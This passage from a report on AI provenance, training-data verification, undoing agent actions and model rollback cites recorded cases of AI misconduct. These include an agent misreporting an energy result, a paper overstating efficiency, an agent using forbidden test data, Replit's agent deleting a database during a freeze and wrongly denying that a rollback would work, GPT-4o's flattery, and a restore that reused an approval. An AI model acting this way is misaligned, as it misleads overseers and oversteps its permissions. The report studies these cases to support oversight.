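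The connections between nodes describe what happened. A training run used a dataset and generated a model, and a responsible party was associated with the run. The graph can also show that one party acted on behalf of another, and the second party then keeps some of the responsibility. This partly records "by whom" in the sense Bryson wanted, because the graph can connect the filter change to data agent 12 and the agent to the engineer who gave it the job. W3C also lets the record attach a plan to an activity, meaning the steps the responsible party intended to follow. An agent's instructions can be recorded as a plan, and a company can add approvals and waivers as entities.

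The definition of an entity includes "fixed aspects" so that a record can represent things that change. In W3C's example, someone drives a car from Boston to Cambridge, and the record can treat "car in Boston" and "car in Cambridge" as two entities. Likewise, the filter file is one node before the edit and another after it.

However, using a dataset in training doesn't prove that it influenced the model. A training script may open a dataset and skip every document in it. Similarly, a painter may mix a colour and never put it on the canvas, and the W3C standard would not normally count the painting as derived from that paint. The standard leaves the record keeper to decide when one entity derives from another.

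### Naming files by their contents

A hash of a file's contents, the kind of code that protects the log, is a better name for a node than a file path. The hash ties the node to exactly one version, whereas somebody can later save a different file under the same path. Two engineers who calculate the same hash have the same file, wherever they found it. For a dataset of a million files, the company can hash each file and then hash the list of hashes.

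Hashes can also expose faults in experiments that don't show up in the scores. In *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation*, Wong (2026) ran AI systems through 1,445 trials on six machine-learning tasks. A model proposed changes to training code, and a separate program recorded what happened. Hashes of the tasks' state showed that a reset had failed, so Wong reran the affected series of trials.

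An identifier that merely looks like a hash may offer none of this protection. Each trial in Wong's record has five identifiers, for the proposal, the code change, the run, the measurement and the decision, and the program derives all five from the trial's ID. They link the parts of the record but would stay the same if someone altered a file. Only the code change has a separate hash that depends on its contents. Wong reports complete provenance for all 1,445 trials and explains that the design guarantees it.

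Correcting even a typo changes a file's hash, so the graph needs an explicit link to show that the new file is a revision of the old one.

### Trackers, signatures and model calls

Companies can fill in much of the graph automatically with experiment trackers such as MLflow and Weights & Biases, which store each run's settings, measurements, code version and software environment. Wong objects that trackers record runs that already exist but do not govern which ones an agent attempts. In a matched comparison, a loop that logged only successful trials left no record of 43 out of 50. If every trial had failed, its log would have looked the same as if none had been run. Missing trials make a model harder to judge, because the best score from 50 attempts is weaker evidence than the best from seven. Wong's recording program opens an entry before each trial starts and closes it with the outcome,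 even after a crash.

Version control can hide failures in a similar way. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a project in which the agent saved one code version for every hypothesis it accepted and removed the rejected ones from its working files. The code history alone would therefore show only the accepted hypotheses. The rejected ones were kept in a separate research log, and a tracker recorded every job on the cluster.

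Signing a model lets others detect whether its files have been replaced. The developer hashes the files that make up the model, including its weights and configuration, and signs the list of hashes. Anyone who later loads the model can check its files against the list, so a training run's record can identify the model it started from more reliably than by folder name. A valid signature shows that the key holder approved these files, but it isn't evidence of how the model was trained. A model trained on the wrong documents can still have a valid signature. The developer can also sign a list of the datasets and code used to produce the model, but that list could still be false.

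These signatures are little help with a model that runs on another company's servers, because the customer has no weights to hash. The provider may also change the model behind a name. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes an auditing tool that records both the model name it requested and the name the provider reported. A mismatch gives the investigator a lead, but neither field would reveal a change if the provider kept the same name.

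None of these tools links an agent's prompts to what happened afterwards. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C standard to do this. Its graph has nodes for the AI agent, each tool use, each model call, the prompt, the response, and the model's name, provider and settings. Programmers mark the tools they want to track and send model calls through a small piece of recording software, which adds the nodes as the work happens.

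The example application is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For every layer, a physics simulation scores the possible control settings and an agent picks one. Each decision feeds into the next, so one bad choice on layer 2 could affect thousands of later layers. With the graph, a researcher can trace a surprising decision back to the prompt and response behind it, and then to the sensor data. The researcher can also trace forwards to see which later decisions depended on that decision.

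Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. They showed that such queries are possible on a workflow that imitated the printer's. The printer's live connection to the simulation was still under development. They did not measure how often the graph led anyone to the true cause of an error. The first version recorded only an agent's name and identifier, although the design allows it to record the versions of the agent's model and tools.

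### The graph of the invented case

For the fictional company, part of the lineage graph would look like this. The last row is an addition to the story.

| Activity | Used | Produced | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit, day 0 | Filter file (0.7); request for more data | Filter file (0.4) | Agent 12, for an engineer |
| Filtering, day 0 | Raw documents; filter file (0.4) | Dataset 1 | Agent 12, for an engineer |
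| Fine-tuning, days 2–5 | Dataset 1; base model; training code | Model A | Team A |
| Writing text, days 5–9 | Model A; prompts | Model A's outputs | Team B |
| Assembling data, day 9 | Model A's outputs; licensed text | Dataset 2 | Team B |
| Training, from day 9 | Dataset 2; base model; training code | Model B | Team B |
| Coding, day 12 | Model A; a request | New version of an evaluation script | A coding agent, for another engineer |

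Suppose someone in team B notices that model B gives odd answers. A backward query starts at model B, finds the activity that produced it, then everything that activity used, and repeats this until it runs out of recorded origins. One of the paths is:

Model B ← training ← Dataset 2 ← assembling data ← Model A's outputs ← writing text ← Model A ← fine-tuning ← Dataset 1 ← filtering ← filter file (0.4) ← edit ← request for more data

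The query also returns the licensed text, both base models, the prompts and the training code, any of which could have caused the problem. To narrow the list, the team can compare this graph with the graph of the last model that behaved normally and look for the first difference. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes a 2014 method for making such comparisons between two runs of the same workflow.

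The engineer who finds the faulty filter on day 20 needs a forward query, which starts at the filter file with the 0.4 threshold and collects everything downstream: dataset 1, model A, its outputs, dataset 2 and model B. The query also collects the new evaluation script and every score calculated with it since day 12, including scores for models unrelated to the filter.

This list contains everything the change could have affected, including items it did not affect. Documents with a quality score above 0.7, for example, would have passed under the old threshold too. If the filter stored a score for each document, the engineer could focus on those between 0.4 and 0.7, and if there were only a dozen, the company might reasonably leave model B unchanged. The list also omits the deleted cache and the forum post, because neither came from the filter. To find those, the engineer would search for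 all activities associated with agent 12.

A missing connection harms the forward query more than the backward one. If a member of team B had pasted model A's outputs into a spreadsheet by hand, the forward query would stop at the outputs and model B would look unaffected. The backward query from model B would end at a spreadsheet with no recorded origin, so the gap would be visible. A company can guard against such gaps by refusing to start a training run on any file whose origin is missing from the graph.

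### Why a complete record may not repeat the run

Even a graph that records every file, setting and approval does not guarantee an identical rerun. The order of calculations can change the result because computers round numbers. For example, a machine that keeps four digits rounds 1000.4 to 1000, so adding 0.4 to 1000 twice still gives 1000. If it adds the two small numbers first and then adds 1000, it gets 1000.8, which rounds to 1001. During training, many chips calculate parts of a sum at the same time, and the order in which the system combines them can vary between runs. Each training step starts from the weights left by the last one, so tiny differences can grow. Engineers can force a fixed order in some systems, but this usually slows training.

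Training also uses random numbers, for example to set the initial weights and shuffle the data. A program generates them from a starting number called a seed, and anyone who lacks the seed cannot repeat the sequence. Results can also differ because a new version of a software library may do the same calculation in another way. Data can also be lost. The agent in the invented case deleted a cached dataset, and a hash of that dataset would confirm that a surviving copy is the right one, but the data could not be recovered from the hash.

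It therefore helps to specify which kind of repetition a record is supposed to allow:

- **Exact repetition** produces identical weights, and anyone can confirm this by comparing hashes.
- **Statistical repetition** produces different weights, but the new model's results fall within the range that comes from changing the seed.
- **Documentation** shows what the developers did, without enabling anyone to do it again.

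Team A would need statistical repetition to find out whether the filter caused a change in model A's behaviour. It could fine-tune five copies on the data from the old filter and five on the data from the new one, with different seeds, and see whether the two groups differ by more than the copies within each group. This may be affordable for a short fine-tuning run. For the months-long run behind a base model, a company can often realistically offer only documentation, perhaps with exact repetition of a few small parts.

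The agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) had to provide a single command that regenerates every reported number, table and figure without calling an AI model. A reviewer can therefore repeat the analysis, even though the agent might choose a different research question if it were run again.

Public research systems often don't release what a reviewer would need to reproduce a run. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems and found that 83% released their code but only 38% released the necessary seeds or execution traces. One person did the main coding of the systems from published material, and nobody tested whether the released code still works. The sample also contains little evidence about what AI companies keep internally.

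### Testing a developer's claim about its training data

A lineage graph is the developer's own account. An outsider may want to know whether the developer really trained the model on the listed data, especially if the developer has a reason to leave something out. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a way to test this, called proof of training data. The developer gives a verifier a transcript of the training run, with the data in the order it was used, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints saved along the way. The verifier then looks for signs that the transcript is false.

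The most direct test is to repeat a short segment. Let W₀ be the checkpoint before the segment, W the checkpoint that the developer reports after it, and Ŵ the one that the verifier gets by retraining from W₀. The error is the distance between the two results, divided by the average distance that the weights moved:

error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.5 units apart, the error is 0.05. The verifier has to accept some error because of the rounding differences, but allowing more error makes forgery easier. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so the verifier can only check a few segments this way.

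Another test needs less computation and relies on models briefly memorising what they have just seen. For each text in a segment, the verifier measures how much better the model became at predicting it between the checkpoints before and after, compared with texts outside the training data. The improvement should usually be larger for texts the developer used. Suppose the improvement falls below some threshold for 10% of outside texts and 2% of the claimed training texts. Skipped texts should behave like outside texts, so if the developer skipped a share κ of the claimed texts, about 10% of those skipped texts would fall below the threshold. Then 0.10κ can be at most 0.02, so the developer skipped at most about 20% of the segment.

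A dishonest developer can also try to invent a training history that leads to the model's final weights. It might start the fake run from supposedly random weights that are already close to the final ones, or create training texts that push the weights towards them. To guard against this, Choi and colleagues require the developer to commit in advance to a random seed, which fixes both the initial weights and the order of the data.

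Choi and colleagues' methods caught all the attacks then known from earlier research on a related problem, and could add as little as 1.3% to the computing used in the original run. But the experiments used GPT-2 and the Pythia models, which are tiny by today's standards, though the memorisation effect was clearer in a Pythia model with one billion parameters than in one with 70 million. Choi and colleagues state that the methods are not provably robust. They also consider it nearly certain that an efficient test would miss a change to only a few data points, which matters because a developer may want to hide only a small number of documents.

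The verifier in this protocol sees the data and the weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a broader plan for verifying rules on large training runs, suggests that the developer hand over only hashes of the transcript at first. The checks would then run on a computing cluster that both sides trust, so the verifier never has to see the raw data.

Proof of training data would not have revealed the fault in the invented case. The company could have reported dataset 1 truthfully and passed every test, because the tests check only which data went into the model, not whether they should have been there.

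### Reports that do not match the record

*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a research system that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. Someone reading such a paper will usually start with its claims, which may not match the work the system did.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that removed half the connections in a neural network and reported the network's energy use as about 596 picojoules. The results file produced by its code gave 1191.4 picojoules, the same as before the change. The agent had apparently halved the number while writing the report, assuming that hardware would skip the removed connections. Even if a tracker had stored the correct figure, the report would still have been wrong. As Ding and colleagues point out, a discrepancy between an agent's report and the tracker's log is found only when somebody compares the two,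 and the tracker does not require anyone to do so.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that a record of a workflow is different from evidence for a claim. It discusses a run by The AI Scientist, an automated research system, that aimed to reduce the computation needed for training while maintaining accuracy. Accuracy rose, but so did the computation, and the resulting paper still presented this as improved training efficiency. A complete lineage graph could connect that paper to the correct code and measurements without revealing that they contradict its main claim.

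They propose adding claims to the graph and linking each one to the evidence that supports or contradicts it. They would judge an agent's work by four measures: how many claims have evidence attached, whether the evidence supports them, whether the report discloses conflicting evidence, and how much effort an audit takes. The distinction is useful, but the measures are still a proposal. Somebody also has to decide whether a result supports a claim, and a model that makes both the claim and the link can make the same mistake in both.

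There is better evidence that a well-organised record helps catch errors. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every action, file and code version in a tree of checkpoints, which a separate AI auditor can access. In the first experiment, the researchers took 50 claims from the system's own report on classifying stars, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked the auditor to find the false ones. Over repeated trials with different selections, the auditor's average F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms, was 0.965 out of 1. When the auditor had only the report, its score fell to 0.268. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so without the record the auditor must have missed most of the errors.

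The same auditor did worse with the records of two other research systems because evidence could be hard to find in them. In one example, the report left out a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. The evidence was in the record but scattered across several experiments, and all three auditors missed it. Storing everything is therefore not enough if an auditor can't find the relevant part.

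The second experiment gave eight people an hour to find errors that the researchers had planted in a paper. Four had the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 errors each. The other four also had the checkpoints and the AI auditor, and found an average of 3.5. The difference is large, but the groups were very small, and because one group got both the auditor and the fuller record, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Planted errors also suit this kind of audit, because each one contradicts something in the record. Comparing the paper with the record would not have revealed a flawed analysis that the paper described faithfully, and Queen and colleagues say they did not measure scientific correctness.

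The audits also found an error that nobody had planted. In a project to predict the effects of protein mutations, the research agent had used a set of stored predictions. An auditor traced them to a download of the test data, which the agent had been told to avoid, and identified the round of work in which the download happened. The researchers returned to the checkpoint from the end of round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses and reran the project from round 6.

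## Undoing the actions of a research agent

The researchers on the protein project could return to round 5 because the agent's download had changed nothing outside their own files. Many of a research agent's actions are harder to undo. It can delete data that nobody has copied, or send a message that someone reads a minute later. Whether anyone can undo such an action depends partly on the action and partly on what the company prepared beforehand.

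### Three conditions for exact restoration

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint of November 2026, gives three conditions for restoring exactly the state before an action:

- A full record of the earlier state exists, for example in a version history or a copy made just before the action.
- Whoever is to undo the action can already write that state back without another person's help.
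- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log that stores only fingerprints of files fails the first condition. Even if the log stores the full contents, someone still needs permission to restore them.

Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to sort actions into five classes. One class relies on compensation, in which a new action, such as a refund, offsets an earlier one that cannot be undone exactly.

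| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing, as when the agent reads a file | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
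| R4, irreversible | The action discloses something or destroys it for good | Never act alone |

A registry lists each tool under the class of its broadest effect, and rules about the tool's arguments can then lower the class. These rules need care because a database query that begins with "SELECT" can call a function that changes data, even though it looks like a harmless read. Any tool not in the registry starts at R4. Saving the earlier state first can lower some actions to R1, provided the software confirms the save before the action goes ahead, but it can't lower the class of a disclosure.

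The classes do not measure harm. An agent could switch off a safety check for an hour and then switch it back on, but serious harm might occur during that hour.

### The day-0 actions

Here is how the agent's three actions in the invented case fit the scheme:

| Action | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loosening the filter | R1 | The old threshold is in the version history, and the agent can write it back |
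| Deleting the cached dataset | R1 to R4 | R1 if the agent can restore a backup; R2 if it can rebuild an equivalent dataset at a known cost; R3 if it needs an administrator; R4 if this was the only copy |
| Posting the code excerpt | R4 | Outsiders can read and copy the post before anyone deletes it |

The filter change does the most damage in the story but gets the lowest class, R1. Under the suggested rules, the agent could have made the change and told someone afterwards. The R1 class applies only to the file, not to dataset 1 or model A, and going back to an earlier model is a separate problem. A company that uses these classes therefore still needs somebody to review changes to training data, even when the file is easy to change back.

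### How reliable the classes are

Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It puts 333 tools in R0 and 115 in R4. AI helped draft the registry, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Of these ratings, 75 (50.7%) matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. The disagreement was greatest for R1, the class in which an agent may change things without asking. Sufi put one of the registry's 31 R1 tools in that class and the other 30 in higher classes.

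The 50.7% is not an error rate, because neither set of ratings is known to be right. The reviewer is a co-author who approved most of the ratings in batches, using an AI's suggestions. Some of the disagreement also arises because it is unclear, for example, whether an automatic notification to an outsider counts as disclosure. Waghmare and Sufi decline to call the review independent validation, and say their evidence does not establish that the whole registry is accurate or that it reduces real harm.

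The researchers also applied the classes to 2,158 recorded agent runs and worked out where a gate would have paused the run to request approval. In 29 runs, an attacker's instructions had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The gate would have stopped all 29 actions, while a simpler rule based only on whether a tool reads or writes would have stopped 18.

All 11 additional cases depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, because an agent can put confidential data into the address it requests. Once the agent has read data in a session, the gate raises to R4 any tool that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues in general for keeping this kind of memory of what an agent has done. Most existing permission software checks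 each request separately, so it cannot easily apply a rule that stops an agent from sending messages outside once it has read something confidential.

In the 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have requested approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. The simpler rule would have done so 1,895 times. The extra coverage is worth nine more interruptions, but Waghmare and Sufi had also hoped the classes would reduce interruptions, and they did not. Nobody reran the agents with the gate in place, so it is unknown how people would have answered the requests or what the agents would have done next.

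### Preparing for a mistake

The most direct way to prepare is to save the earlier state before the agent acts. On day 0, the company's software could have copied the cached dataset to storage that the agent cannot delete from, confirmed that the copy was complete, and only then allowed the deletion. The agent was deleting the dataset to free up space, so the copy would have to go to cheaper storage. The company also has to decide how long to keep the copy, because a backup that expires after 14 days is no use for a fault that takes 20 days to find.

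The agent can work on a copy of the files or database, and the company can transfer only the results it accepts. A mistake then affects only the copy. If the agent has to start again from an earlier point, the company should restore both the files and the agent's working text to that point. Otherwise the agent may treat work that no longer exists as finished, or find files that it has no record of making. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both and keeps a memory of earlier attempts, so that the agent can use what it learned from them.

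Staging means preparing a change and putting it into effect as separate steps. The agent could write its forum post and leave it in an outbox until a colleague has removed the company's code. This is particularly useful for R4 actions, which nobody can undo or remedy once they have happened. Databases offer something similar called a transaction, a group of changes that a program can cancel until it commits them. However, the agent's tools have to support transactions. Waghmare and Sufi tested a database tool that committed every update before returning a result, so a later command to cancel had no effect.

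### Compensating in reverse order

A job that takes hours cannot easily stay uncommitted, because other people need the data it has locked. The saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced for databases in 1987, splits a long job into small transactions and pairs each with a compensating action. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the most recent. Suppose an agent reserves time on a cluster, uploads a dataset and starts a training job. To back out, it should stop the job, then delete the dataset, then release the reservation. If it deleted the dataset first, the running job would probably crash.

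*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adapts this to agents. Programmers cannot write an agent's recovery in advance because the agent chooses its steps as it goes. RAC logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it goes backwards through the log and compensates for each call, then gives the agent a summary of what it has undone so the agent can continue. Developers can specify that "cancel flight" compensates for "book flight", or let a language model find such pairs.

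On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, an agent can succeed by completing a task or by handing over one it cannot do, as long as it leaves no mess. An ordinary agent succeeded in 82% of airline tasks and 45% of telecom tasks. With RAC, it succeeded in 97% and 99%. SagaLLM, a rival system in which a model plans the work and its compensations beforehand, did about as well, with 97% and 100%.

RAC's developers also devised a harder task in which an agent books flights for three people and the third booking always fails, so the agent must cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three attempts, SagaLLM in one and the ordinary agent in none. When the developers switched to GPT-5.4, a model with stronger reasoning, RAC failed all three times. Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, and the developers had to repair SagaLLM's code before they could test it.

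A more serious weakness is that RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if it cannot find a compensating action. Perera and colleagues chose this because an agent that prints text to a screen cannot unprint it, and raising an error every time would be intolerable. But RAC therefore also treats posting to a forum without a delete button as harmless. Waghmare and Sufi's default of R4 for unknown tools is much safer for a research agent, although staff would have to approve more actions until someone had classified the tools.

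*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes STRATUS, a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud systems and limits how much there is to undo by dividing each repair into short transactions. STRATUS saves a checkpoint for each transaction and keeps a stack of its actions. It uses a single score for the severity of the system's problems to decide whether to keep a transaction or have an "undo agent" reverse it. This is meant to prevent a failed repair from leaving the system worse off, but it depends on what the score measures. If the score covered only outages, a repair that ended an outage by making private data public could look like an improvement. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the research, notes that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

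### Looking for a way back before acting

Kang and colleagues' own system, POLAR, searches for a way to undo an action before the agent takes it. People first write a list of the tools in a domain, with the actions that reverse or compensate for them. POLAR then assembles a sequence of undo steps, π, and scores each step u between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores w, the list writer's confidence in the entry. A compensating action scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss represents something like a cancellation fee. Irreversible actions score 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

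φ(π) = min φ(u)

If one step has an exact inverse with a score of 1 and another has a compensation with w = 0.9 and a loss of 0.2, the second step scores 0.72. The sequence takes the lower score, so POLAR would block it for falling below 0.80. Taking the minimum makes sense because reversible steps do not make up for one that nobody can reverse.

Kang and colleagues tested six models in three areas of customer service. POLAR improved average task scores in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and area. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks with POLAR, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In retail, five of the six did worse, one by 0.24. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately want even though the agent cannot reverse them.

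The airline gains may not come from the search for an undo. In one variant, the researchers removed every usable inverse from the airline list, so POLAR blocked nearly all changes. This raised one model's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests, so refusing more requests may have been enough to produce the gains. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that task scores do not measure prevented harm. POLAR also does not carry out the undo steps, so its verdict is a systematic guess that they would work.

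A company can also look at reversibility before it gives an agent any tools. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, define the reversibility ratio of a task T as

ρ(T) = (tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse) / (all tools available for T)

Suppose an agent has ten tools: six for reading, two whose actions can be exactly reversed, one whose effects it can only compensate for, and one for posting on forums. The first eight count as reversible, so its ratio ρ is 8/10, or 0.8. Without the posting tool, the ratio would be 8/9, or about 0.89. Zhai and colleagues conclude that an agent which takes n actions will on average take at least (1 − ρ)n that are costly or impossible to undo. This follows only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often, and an agent with a ratio of 0.8 could use its posting tool for every action.

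They also propose a rule for when a user changes the instructions partway through. The agent finds the earliest completed action that conflicts with the new instructions and has no exact inverse, goes back to just before it, and keeps all earlier work. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, agents that followed this rule discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, whereas agents that started again from scratch discarded 11.41. The quality of the results was similar, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5. But agents that followed the rule used more tokens, about 137,000 per run compared with 117,000 for a full restart.

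### Penalising the loss of options

An older line of research tries to make the agent itself prefer actions that keep its options open. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by collecting rewards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward for each action:

reward − β · d(s; s′)

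Here s is the state after the action, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty d, called relative reachability, is the average loss of access to all possible states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of all states, |S| is their number, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can reach another state x from s. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can certainly reach x and 0 if it cannot.

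Suppose only two things can vary in the invented company, the filter threshold (0.7 or 0.4) and the cached dataset (present or gone). An agent that does nothing can still reach all four possible states. If the agent lowers the threshold, it can still reach all four because it can raise the threshold again, so the penalty is 0. If it deletes the only copy of the dataset, it can no longer reach the two states in which the dataset is present, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5.

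Some earlier methods based the penalty only on whether the agent could return to the baseline. An agent that had broken one vase then received the maximum penalty and had no reason to avoid breaking the next ninety-nine. Relative reachability fixes this by increasing the penalty with each broken vase, because each one makes more states unreachable.

Choosing the baseline is difficult. If it is the state at the start, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one test, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a hungry person could not eat it. If the baseline is instead a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt may put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its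 latest action, and simulate some way ahead to include delayed effects.

Calculating the penalty requires a list of every possible state and a way to work out which states lead to which. This is feasible in the small grid worlds of Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, but no company could list the states of its research cluster. The penalty also doesn't cover anything the states leave out. In the four-state example, lowering the threshold incurs no penalty because the states do not include the documents in dataset 1. Krakovna and colleagues call the method a source of ingredients for a solution, since it may create bad incentives they have not considered. A penalty only discourages the agent from closing off options, so the company still needs backups in case the agent does so anyway.

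### When the undo causes damage

Restoring a file from even a perfect backup can erase work done since the backup was made. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, made a later edit as a colleague might, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the whole saved file erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. A more cautious program, which restored a file only if it had not changed since the agent's edit, protected the later work but left the agent's mistake in place. A three-way merge, which compares the saved version, the agent's version and the current one, worked best. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when they were in separate paragraphs. When they overlapped, it changed nothing and left the decision to a person.

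They found the same problem in a database, where deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had added to it. Afterwards the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that only compared it with the starting state would have reported a perfect recovery.

In Git, the version control program that most software teams use, the usual command for undoing the latest commit (a saved set of changes) worked in ordinary cases. But when a colleague had made a commit after the agent, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's. In another test, it restored the files but lost the markers Git uses to track a merge in progress. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to find failures and tried each on two small examples, so the tests show that such failures happen but not how often.

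An agent can also repeat an outside action after being restored to an earlier checkpoint. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends Bob $500. Bob's receipt service then returns a faulty response that crashes the agent. The software restores the agent to a point before the payment, so it has no memory of paying and pays again. Banks normally catch duplicates by their reference number, because an ordinary program sends the same number when it retries. A language model generates a new one, so the bank treats the second payment as separate. In a test with a simulated bank, all ten restored agents paid twice, and none of the ten that were not restored did. A research agent could order the same cloud servers twice in this way.

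Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also restore an approval it has already used. If a manager gives an agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's data, an employee can restore the agent to the moment before it used the approval and have it delete another customer's data as well. This worked in both attempts when the server checked only the approval's signature, but failed when the server kept its own list of used approvals. Any company whose agents need permission for large training runs could easily take the same precaution.

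Zheng and colleagues propose recording irreversible calls outside the checkpoint. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with that record. If the call means the same as an earlier one, the system returns the earlier response instead of repeating the call. If it differs, the system blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. They have not built this yet, and the model could misjudge whether two calls match. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) has since tested how five agent frameworks behave when they resume from a checkpoint, and offers a fix for the component that saves and loads checkpoints.

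The two classification schemes disagree about messages that someone has already read. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery to outsiders in R4. Which scheme is right depends on what was wrong with the message. A correction is enough if the message gave the wrong time for a meeting, but it cannot make a secret confidential again. Deleting the day-0 forum post cannot do that either, although the company can replace any passwords in the excerpt.

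### Checking what the agent says about recovery

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. The agent told him a rollback would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back.

The agent's mistake was fairly harmless because Lemkin did not rely on its answer. Had he believed it, he might have spent days rebuilding records that he could have restored in minutes. The opposite mistake would be worse, because an agent that wrongly reports a good backup gives its user a reason to approve a deletion. In both cases, the agent may only be saying what is plausible for databases in general, without having checked this one. A company should treat such a statement like any other unverified claim by the agent, and have someone look at the backup system or,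 better, try a restore on a spare copy.

Researchers have only begun to test recovery in this way. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, finds that researchers often describe rollback mechanisms but almost never measure how well they work. Database engineers have long set targets for how much recent work a failure may destroy and how long recovery may take. *UndoBench* (2026) takes a step towards this for agents. It has 36 workflows and 36 faults that interrupt them, and it measures separately whether an agent can do a task and whether it can recover from a fault. A company running its own recovery drills can also ask the agent beforehand whether the restore will work and how long it will take, then compare the answer with the result.

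## Rolling back a model and everything built from it

In the invented case, undoing what the agent did on day 0 does not change model A, which has already been trained on the documents that the looser filter let through. To remove the effect of those documents, the company has to return to a version of the model that was not trained on them. It also has to deal with everything that people and agents have made with model A since day 5.

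### The procedure

Teams that train large models go back to earlier checkpoints all the time. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) gives three occasions for it: an error, a stuck run, and an anomaly such as a sudden jump in the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data. The fault is usually fresh, so the team can simply restart from the latest checkpoint. A fault that surfaces after the model has gone into use takes more work:

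1. **Find the last sound checkpoint.** The lineage graph shows that the fine-tuning run began to read dataset 1 on day 2. Every checkpoint saved after that is suspect, which leaves the copy of the weights that the run started from.
2. **Restore what belongs with it.** The weights are enough to run the model. To continue training, the team also needs the matching code and settings, the place in the data where the run had got to, and the running averages that the training program uses to size its next adjustments. It also needs the old filter file, or the new run will repeat the fault.
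3. **Test it.** The tests have to come from before the fault too, so the team should not use the evaluation script that an agent rewrote with model A on day 12.
4. **Withdraw the faulty version.** Engineers redirect every service, agent and scheduled job that calls model A. They keep one copy under lock for the investigation.
5. **Treat the descendants.** These include model B, the agents' stored notes and the code that model A wrote.

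### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI went through much of this in public after an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence:

- **Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April.** OpenAI rolled out the update.
- **Sunday 27 April.** After two days of watching early use and feedback, staff concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm.
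- **Monday 28 April.** They began a full return to the previous version. It took about 24 hours, because they wanted to keep the service stable.

Before launch, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the positive results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports from users after launch, as well as concern among AI experts and former executives.

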